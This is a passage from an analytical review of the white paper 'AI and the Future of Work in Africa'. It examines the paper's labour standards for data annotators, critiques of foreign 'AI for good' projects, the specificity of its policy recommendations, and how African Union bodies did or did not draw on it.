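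O'Neill and colleagues argue that because digital work can move easily, clients may send jobs elsewhere if one country, such as Kenya, passes stricter labour rules. They therefore want common standards worldwide and coordinated policies among African countries. In the meantime, they recommend the Fairwork AI Principles, a voluntary set of minimum standards modelled on efforts in the garment industry. A large company in the Global North would write the principles into its contracts, requiring every supplier to meet them wherever it operated.

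This approach deals with the problem of moving jobs, but only among companies that sign up. A company that refuses can still hire the cheapest supplier. The white paper states that the approach has raised standards in companies that commit to it, citing a 2023 article by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and others. Graham also co-wrote the white paper, so the evidence is not independent.

The fear of losing jobs is stronger for some tasks than for others. A company can quickly move the labelling of street photographs from Nairobi to Manila, but it needs Yoruba speakers to rate answers in Yoruba. If developers' demand for African-language data grows, African annotators and governments should have more bargaining power than the white paper assumes.

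### Whether "AI for good" increases dependence

In *AI in Africa. Preliminary Notes on Design and Adoption* (2023), Muhammad Adamu and Makuochi Nkwo go further than the white paper and question the motives behind charitable technology projects. They argue that the phrase "AI for good" makes a company's interests look like the common good. Once a foreign company supplies the tools, they write, its interests can shape which problems people try to solve, and users may end up paying subscriptions indefinitely. They name Google's Nuru, which identifies cassava diseases in Tanzania, and Microsoft's FarmBeats, which offers advice on productivity. They call both farming projects commendable, but give no prices, contracts or accounts from farmers to show that either one created dependence.

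Barrett and colleagues write that African data scientists often lack the computing power for large projects, so they accept unfair agreements with powerful organisations that have it. Efforts to improve the situation can also depend on funding from such organisations. According to AI4D's *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, a hub for African-language AI is preparing guidance on licensing and attribution, and its backers include Google.org and Microsoft AI for Good.

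The white paper's author list, which gives no affiliations, also includes a Muhammad Adamu. He is probably the Lancaster University researcher who wrote the critique with Nkwo, though the shared name and field do not confirm it. The Lancaster researcher studies how people in Africa use and design computers, a subject on which O'Neill has also published. In *No More Solutionism or Saviourism in Futuring African HCI* (2022), the Lancaster researcher had already objected to accounts of Africa that dwell on what it lacks. If he is the same person, at least one strong critic of companies like Microsoft helped write the white paper.

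In the white paper, O'Neill and colleagues concede much of the objection, warning that the high cost of developing models could make African countries more dependent on foreign firms and contribute to "technological neo-colonialism". In response, they propose supporting African companies and researchers, giving communities control of their data, and involving users at every stage, starting with the choice of problem. They also want to strengthen grassroots groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages.

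These proposals would help Africans build more for themselves, but they leave out the terms on which a foreign company should take part. O'Neill and colleagues do not discuss who should own a jointly built model or what happens to its users if the company withdraws. Microsoft published the white paper, so its own projects were the natural place to start, but a footnote cites FarmVibes.Bot, a Microsoft chatbot for farmers, only as an example of a useful tool.

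The Murang'a map is a practical but partial answer to this question. The Kenya Space Agency already hosts an early version, and the student model runs on free satellite images. But the teacher model used to train it needed commercial images, and most of the paper's authors worked for Microsoft. The agency would depend much less on the company if it could retrain the model for another county on its own.

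## What the papers recommend and how policy bodies used them

Each of the four main chapters of *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* ends with recommendations. The executive summary reduces them to four: invest in infrastructure and education, write inclusive AI policies, design AI to complement human skills, and prioritize Africa-centric AI. Most of the advice in the chapters is for governments. It is organized by theme, so a minister or company director would have to read all four chapters to find what is relevant.

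### What governments should do

O'Neill and colleagues call for investment in digital infrastructure and in village transport, schools and health care, which they hope would give people less reason to move to cities. They also recommend bringing AI into every school subject, teaching through questions that pupils investigate, and offering incentives for skilled technology workers to stay in Africa. They do not rank these proposals, so the many education ministries that have yet to put even computer skills in the curriculum would have to decide what to do first.

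The white paper also recommends stronger social safety nets for people whose jobs AI changes or removes. In rich countries, such schemes often depend on a record of formal employment, which a street vendor or hairdresser does not have. The paper does not explain how a safety net would reach the informal sector. It mentions a basic income as a possible way to reward care, teaching, art and environmental work, but gives no amount. Paying one dollar a month to each of Africa's 1.4 billion people would cost almost $17 billion a year.

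Other proposals concern who takes part in decisions. Governments should consult young people, community leaders, academics and businesses on AI policy, and revise it as the technology changes. Formal workers should be able to negotiate over AI through unions and works councils, and informal workers through collectives. The collectives are one of the better ideas in the white paper, because they could also tell governments which tools their members use.

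### What companies should do

O'Neill and colleagues recommend that companies be open about how their AI systems work, reduce bias in them, and involve users starting with the choice of problem. They also suggest that workers share the gains from higher productivity through shorter hours at the same pay. Employers have little reason to offer this unless workers can bargain for it.

The papers' most concrete technical proposal is to build smaller models that run on basic smartphones, or services that people can reach by text message or USSD, a system of text menus that works without an internet connection. This would help the many people who lack a suitable phone or cannot afford mobile data. For people who cannot read the messages or menus, the white paper recommends interfaces with little or no text. Voice could serve both groups, but when the white paper came out, speech models still handled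 African accents and speakers who mix languages poorly.

For data annotators, the main recommendation is that companies adopt the Fairwork standards.

### Universities, funders and grassroots groups

The white paper proposes a research agenda that Africans lead and own. Researchers would measure how generative AI changes work in each sector, and map young people's skills at local, national and regional level to find which are lacking. O'Neill and colleagues want social scientists and humanities scholars to be central to designing AI, and they encourage methods that learn from small datasets. The agenda would fill some of the largest gaps in their evidence.

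The recommendations include more funding but do not specify who should provide it. The source of funding affects what "own" means. African universities led the survey of AI education by Aryee and colleagues, but Microsoft paid for it. The white paper has no rule for deciding whether such a study counts as Africa-owned, or what control a foreign funder may keep.

The white paper also recommends supporting grassroots groups such as Masakhane, and Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa, two networks for people who work on AI and data science. According to O'Neill and colleagues, these communities matter more in Africa than in regions where large companies or strong regulators shape the field. Students find mentors through them, and entrepreneurs find co-founders. Moletsane (2026), in *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, also credits Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa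 with strengthening local expertise. But the white paper only calls on others to "amplify" their work, which could mean anything from funding to publicity.

### How specific the recommendations are

None of the white paper's recommendations includes a cost estimate, a deadline or a measure of success. Most address broad groups such as governments, businesses and civil society rather than a particular ministry or agency. The Fairwork proposal is the closest to a plan because it specifies who should act (large companies in the Global North) and how (through supplier contracts).

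A one-day workshop was probably too short to produce a budget, and O'Neill and colleagues say they wanted to provoke discussion and action. AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, dated April 2024, two months before the white paper, is more specific. It proposes an African Union AI Fund of $100 million over five years, with 70 percent going to start-ups and the rest to research in start-ups and universities. Eight people are listed as contributors to both documents, including Vukosi Marivate, Barbara Glover and Chinasa T. Okolo.

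Under the proposal, start-ups would share $14 million a year, or about $255,000 for each of the African Union's 55 member countries. That might help a few young companies in each country, but it would not pay for much computing power.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an African AI Safety Institute, tests of AI systems in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. In a few years, outsiders will easily be able to check whether these exist.

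Under the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the union and its members are to spend 2025 and 2026 setting up governance frameworks, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. The union plans to track progress with an index of each country's readiness for AI and a public dashboard. The strategy has no overall budget, so its dates depend on money that the union still has to raise.

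### Whether regulation would hold back innovation

According to the white paper's chapter on macroeconomics, "legal regimes that excessively constrain innovation" could slow the adoption of AI. The chapter on Africa-centric AI recommends "robust regulatory oversight" to prevent misuse and protect workers' rights. Different groups wrote the two chapters, which helps explain the difference in emphasis.

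The positions are compatible. The macroeconomics chapter also calls for companies to use AI responsibly, and the later one recommends balancing oversight with innovation. But neither gives an example of a rule that goes too far or of one that Africa needs. People who agree on "the right amount of regulation" in principle may still disagree about whether a small clinic should need a permit to use an AI diagnosis tool.

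Some rules could even increase the use of AI. If a law required developers to disclose whether they train models on customers' data, and to let customers refuse, it could reassure the small firms that keep confidential data out of free chatbots.

The African Union is more specific about how to combine the two aims. It recommends stricter rules for riskier uses, along with regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test a product under supervision for a limited time or in a limited area. It also proposes an independent ethics board to review plans for new large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The strategy does not remove the tension either, because the board could delay the kind of experiments that sandboxes make easier.

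In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) found proposed AI laws in Africa only in Morocco and Ethiopia, although older laws on matters such as data protection also apply to AI. Excessive AI legislation was therefore still a hypothetical danger in most African countries.

Who regulates AI can matter as much as how strict the rules are. In Ethiopia, according to Yilma and Wodajo, the country's AI institute develops and sells AI products, drafts AI policy and has a mandate to regulate private research and development. A private company could therefore be regulated by a competitor. The African Union recommends independent oversight bodies, which would avoid this conflict of interest. The white paper does not discuss who should regulate AI.

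### Promotion by AUDA-NEPAD

AUDA-NEPAD publicized the white paper in a 2024 blog post of the same title, *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*. The post contains a summary of the paper's four chapters, a link to the full text and an invitation to webinars. It is part of a series for the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, ten experts who advise the union and its members.

AUDA-NEPAD helped to produce the white paper, so its endorsement is not independent. The post credits the panel's secretariat as one of the paper's developers. Two of the post's six writers, Barbara Glover and Bhekani Mbuli, also co-wrote the white paper, as did all four people who give their reflections in the post. One of the four, the Ghanaian entrepreneur Joseph Berkoh, recalls joining the project to ask how open multinational technology companies are to involving local people in decisions about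 their AI work, a question the post does not answer.

The post also repeats some of the white paper's weaker evidence. One "Did You Know?" note repeats the unclear claim about South Africa's growth, and another repeats the old figure on computer skills in schools. The post promises "insights from diverse workers", although the white paper has no sample of workers. It also calls the white paper a roadmap, but the white paper includes no dates or costs.

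### The African Union's strategy

The white paper describes the African Union's AI strategy as "underway". The union's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, about a month after Microsoft published the paper. Some of the paper's footnotes cite web pages accessed on 7 June, so it came out less than six weeks before the vote.

The white paper and the strategy both promote Africa-centric AI, research led by Africans and efforts to keep skilled people on the continent, and both refer to Ubuntu, a philosophy that stresses people's ties to their community. But most of the strategy was drafted too early for the published white paper to have affected it. Yilma and Wodajo trace the strategy to 2019, when African communications ministers asked for a working group on AI. By May 2022 AUDA-NEPAD and the panel on emerging technologies were reportedly drafting a continental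 strategy, though it was unclear whether this was part of the same process. Ministers approved an outline of the strategy's main elements in November 2023, the month of the Nairobi workshop, and the African Union held online consultations in April 2024.

The strategy's footnotes cite a 2021 report on AI from AUDA-NEPAD and the panel, but not the white paper. The drafters were therefore willing to use the agency's work. The acknowledgements name three people from AUDA-NEPAD, none of whom co-wrote the white paper. Colleagues could still have passed on ideas from Nairobi in conversation.

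Shared sources explain the resemblance at least as well. Both documents use McKinsey's 2023 report on generative AI and refer to the African Union's Data Policy Framework. The white paper also cites work by the researcher Rachel Adams, whom the union thanks for contributing to the strategy. Adams later co-wrote the proposals on AI safety with Segun. In such a small field, people often reach the same recommendations because they read and work with one another.

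Even if the white paper directly influenced the strategy, that would not mean it influenced law, because member countries have to turn the strategy into policies of their own. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the African Union adopted the strategy mainly to present a common African position in negotiations over the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. They quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, describing the strategy and a companion document as "advocacy instruments". A national law or budget that drew on the white paper would be much stronger evidence of its effect.

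AUDA-NEPAD published a continental AI roadmap in February 2025 to complement the strategy. Any overlap between the roadmap and the white paper could simply reflect AUDA-NEPAD's involvement in both.

### Citation and advice

The white paper is also missing from both the 63 works selected for *Whose responsibility?* (Eke, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on responsible AI in Africa, and the review's reference list. The selected works were published between 2010 and 2025 and include reports, blogs and preprints as well as journal articles.

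The omission is more striking because the review by Eke and colleagues covers other work by the white paper's contributors, including an article on copyright that Marivate co-wrote and a chapter that Okolo co-wrote. The review's co-authors include a Muhammad Adamu, probably the Lancaster researcher who also appears to have contributed to the white paper, so at least one member of the team probably knew of it.

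The white paper's absence does not mean that they thought it poor. They searched for terms such as "responsible AI" and "ethics", while the white paper's title is about work. They also limited academic works to those by African scholars, and chose blogs and reports that focused on responsible AI. A review of AI and employment would be a fairer test. Still, the white paper has a whole chapter on Africa-centric AI and makes many of the same criticisms of foreign-built systems, so its absence suggests that it had not become a standard reference on the subject.

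Tadesse also sat on the expert advisory group for *AI for Africa*, a 2024 policy report from the GSMA. He was not an author of the report, so its recommendations should not be attributed to him. His advisory role is also not evidence that the GSMA used the white paper.
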